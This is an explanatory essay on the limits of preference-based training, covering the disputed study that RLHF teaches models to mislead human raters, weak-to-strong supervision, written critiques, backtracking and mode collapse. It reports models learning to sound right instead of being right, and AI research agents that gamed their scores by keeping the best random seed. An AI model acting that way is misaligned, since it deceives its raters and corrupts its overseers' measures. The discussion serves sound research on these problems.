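Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens during training. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passages at all. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to be right, so it can raise its score only by learning to sound right. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

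They then repeated the reading experiment that used the general reward, this time with full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that made the model reason before answering. Reinforcement learning now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement. Even with the cut passages, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen with the original code. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup beyond the missing text.

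The original researchers defend their claim in a reply included in the version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Simulating such people is reasonable, but the human readers in the study did have the passages, and using a reward model that cannot see them is a poor test of whether training favours persuasion over accuracy when both are possible.

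The critics did not repeat the human study, the other reading setting or the programming experiment, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The dispute is about how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training, which the 2024 experiment can't settle.

This criticism applies much less to the figures from before the reinforcement learning. Readers already accepted 41 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers in the comparison, and programmers nearly 30 per cent. A verdict from a reader who errs 42.9 per cent of the time carries only about 0.015 bits of information, assuming right and wrong answers are equally common and readers err equally often on both. A label from a person who is right 84 per cent of the time carries 25 times as much. Such readers could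 hardly steer a model towards better answers even if it produced plenty of them.

However, the rerun by Chandna and colleagues also provides evidence that preferences collected on easier material can carry over to questions that a hurried rater would get wrong. Their reward model was trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who compared chatbot replies to their own requests. With the full text available, training against that reward still made the language model considerably better at answering questions about long stories.

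### When a model outperforms its labels

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. If raters choose the worse answer 16 per cent of the time purely by accident, their mistakes follow no pattern, so a model trained on many of their choices learns what the correct labels have in common. Its own judgements may then be right far more than 84 per cent of the time. This does not work when the mistakes follow a pattern, as with the shared belief about salt and beans.

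In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a capable model can overcome mistakes of this harder sort. They replaced the human rater with a small language model. This model learned a task from correct labels, then labelled new examples, making mistakes that reflected its limited ability. The researchers trained a much larger model on those labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done.

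Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

If the small model is right 60 per cent of the time and the large model could reach 90 per cent with correct labels, then reaching 75 per cent with the small model's labels gives a PGR of 0.5. If the large model only reproduced the small model's answers, its PGR would be 0.

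Burns and colleagues had reason to hope that the model would do more than copy its supervisor, because a large pretrained model may already represent whether a review is positive or whether one sentence implies another. The labels then only have to indicate which concept the task is about, and the model may learn that concept more easily than the supervisor's peculiar mistakes. In the experiments, larger models reproduced fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

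On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. Recovery rose to nearly 80 per cent when the training objective also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were closer in size.

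The results were worst on the task closest to preference-based fine-tuning, predicting which ChatGPT answers human raters had preferred. The large models usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent.

Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question, but their experiments give some hints. Training the large model on the text of the answers, without saying which ones people preferred, increased recovery by roughly 10 to 20 points. This suggests that the concept of a preferred answer was not prominent enough in the model before this training. The large models also increasingly copied the supervisor's mistakes during training. Stopping at the best moment, which in this test required the correct labels, added about 5 points. Together, the two measures brought recovery to 30 to 40 per cent.

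Part of the explanation may be that pretraining teaches a model less about preferences than about the other tasks. Text on the internet makes it fairly clear what a positive review is, but much less clear how long an answer should be or when a caveat becomes annoying, so a model may have to learn these from the labels. Random disagreement among the people who labelled the test data would not explain the low figure by itself, because it pulls all three accuracies towards 50 per cent by the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged.

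These experiments support a limited kind of discovery, in which the large model uses what it learned in pretraining to give answers its supervisor would have got wrong. Burns and colleagues describe the supervisor's job as eliciting what the strong model already knows, and they warn that many of their tasks probably appeared in the pretraining text in some form. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit. They report one encouraging case from computer vision, in which a strong model that had seen no labelled images during pretraining learned from a weak image classifier and clearly surpassed it. However, they measured only how well the models judged answers, and left open whether a reward model trained this way would stay reliable when used as the target of reinforcement learning.

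### Weak supervision since 2023

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later proved, for one type of task and under certain assumptions, that a strong model trained by a weaker one outperforms it by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A strong model that ends up agreeing with the weak one about everything therefore has no guaranteed advantage. The paper identifies the weak model's quality and the training objective as the main limits, and recommends against training the strong model for too long. This advice fits the earlier finding that large models gradually learn to copy mistakes.

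*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues with the same first author as the disputed 2024 study, used a weak supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of them recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent a combined 800 hours over five days inventing and testing their own methods. Their best method recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000.

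Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 per cent, shows how the improvement can come from the student's pretraining. The supervisor provides the general direction, but pretraining supplies most of the detail. The program first has the untrained student choose an answer under several differently worded prompts. It then uses the pattern of agreement to estimate when the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong. Where a label seems unreliable, the program gives more weight to the student's choice, and it trains the student on the corrected labels.

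The agents reached the figure of 97 per cent with a great deal of help from the correct labels. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, learn how well these matched the labels, and use the scores to choose their methods. A developer whose raters can't recognise better answers would have no such scores. Some agents also cheated, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. But the final test used examples held back from training, and the best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, so its success can't have been pure luck.

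The methods may not transfer to larger systems either. When the researchers applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, accuracy improved by only 0.5 points, within the noise. The model's initial judgments of those answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited these judgments too crudely, by allowing only a single-letter reply. The model may also have contained little information about what Anthropic's raters preferred, which would be consistent with the poor results on preferences in 2023.

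### Critiques written by a model

The alternative is to improve the labels by helping the raters. The white lines that let raters judge the distance between a robot hand and an object were an early, simple example. With language models, the help is usually a written critique of the answer.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code. The researchers tested it on programs containing deliberately inserted bugs, so they knew what there was to find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The contractors, drawn from the people who rated answers for ChatGPT, typically took 50 minutes per task and still sometimes lacked the knowledge the program required. The contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people.

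A good critique can help raters recognise more in such cases, because they still make the judgement but no longer have to search for the problem. Someone who would never have spotted a bug can often confirm it once a critique names the line and the input that triggers it. Similarly, a reader with three minutes and a long passage could often confirm that a quotation in the argument does not appear in the text if a critique pointed this out.

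This kind of help has worked better in some settings than in others. One of the four methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned by hand trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak supervisor. The best of the four recovered 23 per cent of the gap, so critiques recovered at most that much. But the supervisor was a very small language model, and a person would probably make better use of the same critiques. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with the help of an AI system. It also found that meaningful help is difficult to provide when the judges know that the system is usually right but sometimes wrong, because they have to decide when to overrule it, which takes some understanding of the problem.

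How much critiques help with discovery therefore depends on whether raters can check them. If a critique of the bean recipe includes a reason (salt softens the skins) and a test (cooking two small pots), a sceptical rater can find out that she was wrong and recognise the better answer. If it contains only the claim that salt is better, she can either keep her old belief or defer to the critic. If she defers, her label records the critic's opinion, so training can't go beyond what the critic already knows.

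## Backtracking, a useful reasoning habit that raters mark down

Critiques can help raters catch mistakes, but preference training can miss a better way of answering even when raters judge every pair correctly, because a comparison records which answer is better and not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) argues that this missing information matters most for habits that hurt slightly on most questions and help a great deal on a few. Its main example is *backtracking*, in which a model goes back partway through a problem to check or redo a step.

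### An election in which questions vote for strategies

Zhao and colleagues picture a pretrained model as a stock of learned strategies, and fine-tuning as matching those strategies to questions. For a mathematics problem, one strategy might be to write a clean solution straight away, and another to check every step. A question often doesn't indicate which strategy it needs, so the model sorts questions into a limited number of kinds and treats all questions of one kind alike.

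Choosing a strategy for one kind of question then resembles an election. The strategies are the candidates and the questions are the voters. Each question ranks the strategies by how good an answer they give to it, and the raters' comparisons reveal those rankings. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three questions that the model cannot tell apart. They state it in symbols, which these values fit:

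| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The last column uses the *Borda count*, a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C has the highest total value, but A wins on points because C is a compromise that does well everywhere without ever coming first. Earlier research showed that RLHF follows the same rule when it fits a single reward to comparisons from situations it can't distinguish.

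Under the RLHF formulas, if raters compare every pair of strategies equally often on each question, the fitted reward for A is 0.47 higher than for C. Suppose the reference model uses C 90 per cent of the time and A otherwise. With β at 0.25, the optimal model uses C only 58 per cent of the time, and the expected total falls from 2.27 to 2.17. If the reference model instead used all three strategies equally, training would raise the expected total from 1.77 to 2.02, which is still below the 2.3 from using C alone.

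Better raters would not help, because no rater has made a mistake and no two raters disagree. A better algorithm would not help either, because the comparisons alone do not determine the right choice. If C were worth only 0.6 on the first two questions and 0.1 on the third, the rankings would be the same, but C's total would be 1.3 and A would be the right choice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) independently prove the same point in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another improves the spelling and style of two other answers and so wins two comparisons out of three.

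The loss also depends on the model's limited ability to tell the questions apart. If the model could recognise question 3, the comparisons would be enough to teach it to use B there and A on the other two, for a total of 3.0.

### A simulated rater compares correct answers

Zhao and colleagues think backtracking is a compromise of this kind. They examined DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On ten logic and mathematics problems, the great majority of its backtracks served no purpose. R1 reconsidered correct steps or dropped an approach that was working. A model that could reliably detect its errors could backtrack only when it made one, but models are bad at checking their own work, so R1 backtracks often and catches the occasional real mistake.

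Another small test suggests that reasoning models are better at recovering from errors. The researchers inserted the word "not" after every 100 tokens of a model's output. The accuracy of an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters fell from 40 to 28 per cent, while a similar model trained on R1's reasoning stayed at 56 per cent. Deleting a few characters at the same intervals lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to 24 per cent and the R1-trained model's to 48 per cent.

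To see how preference training would treat backtracking, Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark that includes logic puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question, at a setting that makes its output unusually varied. From the correct answers, the researchers picked one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for human raters, then chose the better one. It was given either standard instructions, modelled on those OpenAI gave its contractors, or a short prompt that asked only which solution was better. The standard instructions discourage overly long or rambling answers.

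The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the answer without backtracking:

| | LiveBench, standard | LiveBench, short | MATH, standard | MATH, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct answer against longest backtracking answer | 52% | 70% | 78% | 94% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | 56% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge | 74% | 78% | 72% | 78% |

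The judge preferred the direct answer more often in every condition, though sometimes narrowly. In the first cell, it chose the direct answer in 52 per cent of pairs and the backtracking answer in 41 per cent, and apparently made no clear choice in the rest. Comparing the shortest answers of each kind reduces the influence of length but doesn't remove it, since the backtracking answer may still be longer. The samples were probably also small, because many questions would not have produced a correct answer of each kind. All the percentages fit totals of 27 pairs for LiveBench and 18 for MATH. If those totals are right, 52 per cent is 14 choices against 11, which could easily be chance, while 94 per cent is 17 against 1.

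The judge may not have been wrong in any of these cases, since both answers were correct and most readers would prefer the tidier one. The harm comes from the combined effect of many such choices. Suppose backtracking raises the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 80 per cent, the two answers in a pair succeed or fail independently, and raters always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Only the backtracking answer is right in 32 per cent of pairs, only the direct one is right in 12 per cent, and both are right or both are wrong in the remaining 56 per cent. If raters choose the direct answer in three quarters of those remaining pairs, backtracking wins just 46 per cent of all comparisons, and training makes it rarer even though it is right more often. If they choose the direct answer in only 56 per cent of the remaining pairs, as the judge did in one condition, backtracking wins 57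 per cent of all comparisons and becomes more common.

The outcome therefore depends on how strongly raters dislike backtracking, and a simulated rater can't show how strongly people do. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of language models as judges, so Gemini's choices ran against a common tendency. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait, let me think" noticeably influence the verdicts of reasoning models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also not specially trained to reason at length. Zhao and colleagues print an example of its backtracking in which it runs into several contradictions and then declares that everything fits. A judge might mark down such a confused answer but still accept orderly checking.

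In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) provide the closest evidence from people. They trained four small models on different kinds of written reasoning about questions of timing, such as which events overlapped. R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and training on step-by-step reasoning generated by a simple program worked worse than training on R1's. They also showed each kind of reasoning to 25 people, who rated R1's the hardest to follow, at about 3.4 out of 5 for ease, compared with 4.6 to 4.8 for the program's. So people can give low ratings to the text that a model learns most from. However, the participants rated clarity and did not choose between answers, and R1's reasoning differs from the program's in much more than backtracking.

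Easy questions can also outweigh hard ones in actual training. *SKIP* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer shorter reasoning. One version of the training data was filtered less strictly for questions that the model got wrong when it stopped reasoning too early. That version shortened the reasoning more, but accuracy fell significantly. *SKIP* suggests that some of the extra questions were so simple that the model could answer them without much thought, and that it learned "lazy thinking habits" from them. A program built the preference pairs, so the result concerns the form of the data rather than human taste.

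### How large the loss can be

The main theorem in *The Limits of Preference Data* is that, for every pretrained model and every method of learning from comparisons, some set of values for the answers makes the trained model worse than the best one training could have produced. The factor by which it is worse, which voting theorists call *distortion*, grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. This is true even with unlimited comparisons, no labeling errors and fresh comparisons throughout training, provided there are far more questions than the model can tell apart.

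A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. A model has 100 strategies and faces ten equally large groups of questions that it cannot tell apart. A different strategy ranks first in each group. After training, the model must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than 10 per cent of the time. Suppose this neglected strategy is worth 1 in the group where it ranks first, and every other strategy is worth 0 there. In the other nine groups, all strategies are worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. The trained model then averages at most 0.019 per question. A model that always used the neglected strategy would average 0.109, nearly six times as much.

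The theorem describes a worst case, in which the values are chosen based on which strategy the training method neglected. The stakes in real questions may be less uneven. The theorem also assumes that training only selects among strategies the model already has. It shows that no method can guarantee a good result from comparisons alone, but it doesn't estimate the usual loss.

Assuming noiseless labels removes a source of information, because inconsistent choices show that a preference is weak. Suppose that raters facing the three-question example choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values in the table as rewards. On questions 1 and 2 they find A and C almost equal, and A wins only 52 per cent of the time. On question 3 the gap is wider, and C wins 62 per cent of the time. Overall, C now beats A in 52 per cent of comparisons and also wins on ranking points. If the raters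 were much more consistent, as though every value were 20 times larger, A would beat C in 59 per cent of comparisons and come first again.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the same effect when the voters are people with different preferences. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss no longer has to grow with the number of alternatives. It depends instead on how consistently each person chooses, though some loss is unavoidable. They also found that the loss from RLHF could grow exponentially with that consistency when training had to stay close to a reference model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and those the reference model gives. Without the mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best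 possible result. These findings should also apply to questions that a model cannot tell apart at all, because the mathematics in that case is much the same. They make the square-root theorem less alarming when a model is trained on fresh comparisons of its own answers.

But they depend on how raters err. Zhao and colleagues prove a second theorem for raters who choose an answer worth u over one worth v with probability u/(u + v). This probability depends only on the ratio of u to v, so raters pick the better answer equally often whether the two answers are worth 1 and 0.5 or 0.01 and 0.005. The loss can then grow at least in proportion to the number of strategies. This bound is larger than the first because the second theorem lets some questions matter far more than others.

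Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies reveal in practice how much a preference matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies are the same even though the accurate advice matters much more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so a reward model has to infer the frequency from similar pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* also points out that real comparisons may not follow the hidden-score model at all. Whitfill and Slocum's objection seems right for backtracking, because a rater who sees two correct solutions may choose the tidy one every time, even if she cares little about tidiness.

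### Asking for scores, or hiding the reasoning

Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, so Zhao and colleagues recommend sometimes asking raters for this. Raters could flag especially poor answers or say how much better one answer is than another. A result from voting theory shows that adding a few scores to the rankings can keep the loss below a fixed factor. The number of scores needed grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from a thousand strategies to a million quadruples it. In the example where backtracking wins 46 per cent of comparisons, if raters value a correct answer at 1 and a tidy presentation at 0.05, backtracking answers average 0.80 and direct ones 0.65, so backtracking ranks higher.

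Whitfill and Slocum tried this with five human raters, who made more than 25,000 judgements of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The raters reported that these judgements took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum then used a version of DPO that fits the stated amounts instead of just the choices. In one test, raters also said which of two models they preferred overall, with the two models differing on only three prompts. Over 401 trials, the new method picked the preferred model 90 per cent of the time, and ordinary DPO 83 per cent.

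The gains were smaller for a language model with 7 billion parameters trained on the new data. On held-out pairs, the new method favoured the answer that raters preferred 51.6 per cent of the time and DPO 51.1 per cent, both barely above chance. When each pair was weighted by the amount raters said they would pay, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. The new method did worse on pairs that differed in style, as one would expect if it gave up small improvements for large ones. Nobody paid anything, so the amounts may be unreliable. A rater who fails to notice that an answer is wrong will not offer to pay for a correction, so the amounts do not help with correct answers that raters fail to recognise.

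Raters could also declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better. Two correct solutions would then count as equal, and answers that backtrack would win 32 of the other comparisons and lose 12. This rule suits tasks where success is close to all or nothing, but it ignores the small differences that matter in tasks like creative writing.

Another proposal is to tell raters to reward backtracking. This would probably work, because researchers already know that backtracking helps. They learned this largely from models such as R1, whose training rewarded correct answers without prescribing how to reach them. Before that, developers had little reason to ask raters to reward more doubt and repetition, and OpenAI's instructions discouraged rambling. Developers can't ask raters to reward a useful habit that nobody has identified yet. Rewarding visible signs of a habit may also teach a model to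 write "wait, let me check" without checking anything.

*Thinking LLMs* (2024) describes a method that avoids this difficulty by hiding the reasoning from the judge model. The model being trained writes thoughts before each response. The judge scores only the response, but training applies to both. The model can thus learn which thoughts lead to better responses, even if people would dislike reading those thoughts. At first the thoughts usually made the responses worse, because earlier training had optimised the model for answering directly.

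Later work suggests that preference training can support long reasoning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, 2025) reports training models to reason at length before replying, using an ordinary preference-based reward model for scoring. The models gained 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks and 1 to 3 points on other tasks such as creative writing. This is strong evidence that learning from preferences need not suppress reasoning, although better chat scores don't show that the models learned to backtrack when they should. For mathematics, developers can also keep the comparison format but choose the preferred response by correctness instead of raters' taste. The usual practice, according to *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), is to pair reasoning that reaches the correct answer with reasoning that reaches a wrong one.

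Neither approach works when no program can check the result and the habit is part of the answer. For example, a travel plan might leave an hour between trains, which is wasted on most trips but occasionally keeps a delay from ruining the whole journey. Raters can see the extra hour, and if they only say which plan they prefer, they may pick the tighter one in most comparisons.

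## How the pretrained model and the raters' taste for the familiar combine to narrow answers

Raters' tastes, such as a preference for the tidier of two correct solutions, can also reduce the number of different answers a model gives. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a chatbot for a joke about drinking, and it kept returning to one pun about scientists who don't trust atoms, though plenty of other jokes about drinking are at least as good. Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few forms although many good ones exist. Mode collapse matters for discovery because raters can't reward an unusual answer that the model has stopped giving.

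Zhang and colleagues blame narrow answers on typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text to unfamiliar text of equal quality. They cite psychological findings that people come to like things just by meeting them often, find easily read statements more believable, and examine information less critically when it fits what they already think. A mild preference for the familiar can lead a chatbot to tell the same joke over and over because training combines that preference with a pretrained model that already favours familiar text, and then amplifies the result.

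### Familiar text counts twice

Familiarity is hard to measure directly, so Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a pretrained model gives to an answer. Pretraining on a huge body of text makes common ways of writing probable and odd ones improbable. They assume that the reward fitted to the raters' choices has two parts:

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here q(x,y) is the true quality of answer y to prompt x, log is the natural logarithm, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters judge on quality alone.

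The formula for the optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). The bias contributes exp(α · log π_ref/β) to that factor, which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The reference probability therefore appears twice, and the two powers add up:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(q(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where γ = 1 + α/β

When α is zero, γ is 1 and the formula is the ordinary one. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the ratios between them.

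γ can be derived by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out, subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding two terms: the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how varied they are, and the average of log π_ref, which measures how typical they are. Both terms have weight β. Typicality bias adds α to the weight on typicality but does not change the weight on entropy, and γ is the first weight divided by the second, (α + β)/β.

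Suppose a model can produce three equally good jokes, and the reference model produces them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. Without the raters' bias towards familiar answers, preference training leaves these shares unchanged. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, γ is 6, and raising the shares to the sixth power and rescaling them gives about 98.5, 1.5 and 0.002 per cent. The third joke falls from one answer in ten to about one in 47,000, even though raters comparing it directly with the first joke would still choose it 29 per cent of the time.

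The bias matters most when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes or stories, because it then breaks the tie. When one answer is clearly better, the quality term usually outweighs the bias, unless that answer is very rare.

In principle α could also be negative, meaning that raters prefer unfamiliar text, and this would spread the answers out. With α at −0.05 and β at 0.1, γ is 0.5 and the three jokes end up at about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. The reviewers of research ideas did give higher overall scores to proposals they found novel. But an idea can seem novel to a reviewer even if the model produces it all the time, so a preference for apparent novelty need not spread the answers out.

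### How much better a novel answer has to be

Suppose the reference model gives a novel answer a probability of one in a million and a standard answer a probability close to 1. Without the raters' bias toward the familiar, the novel answer would need a reward advantage of β · log(1,000,000), or 1.38 when β is 0.1, to offset its low starting probability and make the optimal model give both answers equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer an answer with that advantage about 80 per cent of the time, which a very good new idea might achieve.

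With α at 0.5, the required advantage in true quality is (α + β) · log(1,000,000), or 8.29. Unbiased raters would prefer an answer that much better in all but about one of 4,000 comparisons. Of this advantage, 6.91 cancels the raters' bias and 1.38 makes up for the low starting probability.

If the novel answer's true advantage is 5, the biased raters choose it in 13 per cent of comparisons, and training makes it even rarer. It is an unrecognised answer, even though unbiased raters would almost always prefer it. If its advantage is 7.5, the biased raters choose it 64 per cent of the time, and training makes it several hundred times more common, but the optimal model would still give it only about once in 2,700 answers.

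Weakening the KL penalty by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the required advantage only from 8.29 to 7.05, because the part that comes from the raters' taste for the familiar does not change.

In practice, training may never sample such a rare answer, and an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero however good it is. DPO expresses the reward through the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this implied reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small and undefined where it is zero.

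### Measuring typicality bias

To test whether α is positive in practice, Zhang and colleagues needed answers of equal quality that differed in typicality. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured typicality as an answer's average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see how well the difference in typicality predicted which answer people had rated as more helpful.

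The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama's probabilities and 0.65 with GLM's, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, there was about a 59 per cent chance that raters would judge it more helpful. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

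They also looked at four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. They counted how often the base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 2,500 pairs from each dataset. It did so in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected if probability and preference were unrelated.

These additional results are weaker evidence because the researchers had no separate quality ratings to match on, so good answers may simply be more probable. The larger base models showed higher rates, which would fit either a real bias or larger models being better at recognising good text. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

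HelpSteer is the better test, but matching answers on correctness doesn't control for other kinds of quality. Of two equally correct answers, the more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, and raters may prefer it for that reason. Some of the measured α therefore probably reflects good judgement rather than bias.

The size of α is harder to interpret than its sign. The estimate of 0.57 can't be compared directly with the 0.5 in the examples above, because the two numbers are on different scales. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while their formula for γ uses the log probability of the whole answer. These two quantities differ little for a one-word answer but a great deal for a long one.

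Suppose the standard and novel answers are both 100 tokens long. Their total log probabilities differ by 13.8, or 0.138 per token. If the raters' bias depends on the average log probability per token, as in the HelpSteer analysis, it lowers the novel answer's reward by about 0.08. The true advantage the novel answer needs then rises from 1.38 to 1.46, rather than to 8.29. If both answers were five tokens long, it would need an advantage of about 2.96.

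A small bias can matter when the penalty is weak, because training divides every reward by β. If a novel answer's reward is 0.08 lower, its odds roughly halve when β is 0.1, but fall by a factor of about 2,600 when β is 0.01. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that any positive α narrows the answers, and the data make a positive α likely. It is much less certain how much of the narrowing in real chatbots the bias explains. Zhang and colleagues call its role central, but a regression on existing ratings can't establish that, since they did not train otherwise identical models with and without the bias.

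### A narrow target even with unbiased raters

Removing typicality bias would not guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would look like if training reached its optimum perfectly. They compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, under the usual formula. The constant Z cancels, leaving

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

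If both answers start with the same probability, only the last term remains. With a reward difference of 0.1, raters would pick the better answer just 52.5 per cent of the time. But with β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same difference makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The objective itself specifies this ratio, so a better algorithm would only reach it faster.

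If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are often used in training on mathematics problems, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that such training never promotes a rare correct answer over a common one, though the rare answer can still become more frequent as wrong answers become less so. Suppose a common correct answer starts at 15 per cent, a rare correct one at 1 per cent, and wrong answers make up the rest. With β at 0.1, the wrong answers nearly vanish and the correct ones rise to about 94 and 6 per cent, which keeps the 15 to 1 ratio left by pretraining.

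When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which ends up more probable. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 started out about seven times as probable as another with a reward of 1. By the equation, the two should be equally probable when β is about 0.13. As predicted, the common answer was more probable with β at 0.15, and the better one was more probable with β at 0.10. A weak penalty thus helps a rare answer if its reward is higher, but it also reduces variety. With β at 0.01, the better answer would be about ten billion times as likely as the other. A weak penalty can't help a rare answer that raters scored lower because it was unfamiliar.

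### Reversing the KL divergence

Mode collapse depends on whether the target distribution has many peaks, rather than on the direction of the KL divergence, which is often blamed for it. The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the *reverse* KL, which has a reputation for settling on a single peak, while the *forward* KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), has a reputation for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that these reputations come from cases where the fitted distribution is too simple to match its target. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks under either version.

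With the forward penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again leave the ratios unchanged. A weak penalty again concentrates the answers, because Λ moves very close to the highest reward as β shrinks. The abstract of the version accepted for ICLR 2026 accordingly says that under common settings both penalties tend to put most of the probability on one high-reward region.

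The two penalties differ greatly in degree, however. If the two equally probable answers have rewards 0.1 apart and β is 0.001, the forward penalty leaves the lower-reward answer a share of about 0.5 per cent, while the reverse penalty leaves it one in 10⁴³. An answer that appears once in 200 tries will still occasionally reach a rater, and later evidence could show that it was the better one.

With β at 0.1, the novel answer with a starting probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of only about 0.2 to draw level under the forward penalty, compared with 1.38 under the reverse penalty. The forward optimum can even include an answer to which the reference model gives a probability of zero, if its reward is far enough above that of every other answer, but somebody would have to find that answer first. The forward penalty also doesn't reduce the raters' typicality bias, so in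 the example with α at 0.5, the true advantage that the one-in-a-million answer needs falls only from 8.29 to about 7.1.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that developers have neglected the type of divergence as a way to keep answers diverse when training on checkable problems. The calculations above are consistent with both this claim and that of GX-Chen and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Changing the divergence doesn't guarantee variety, but it can determine whether a less favoured answer appears often enough to be noticed.

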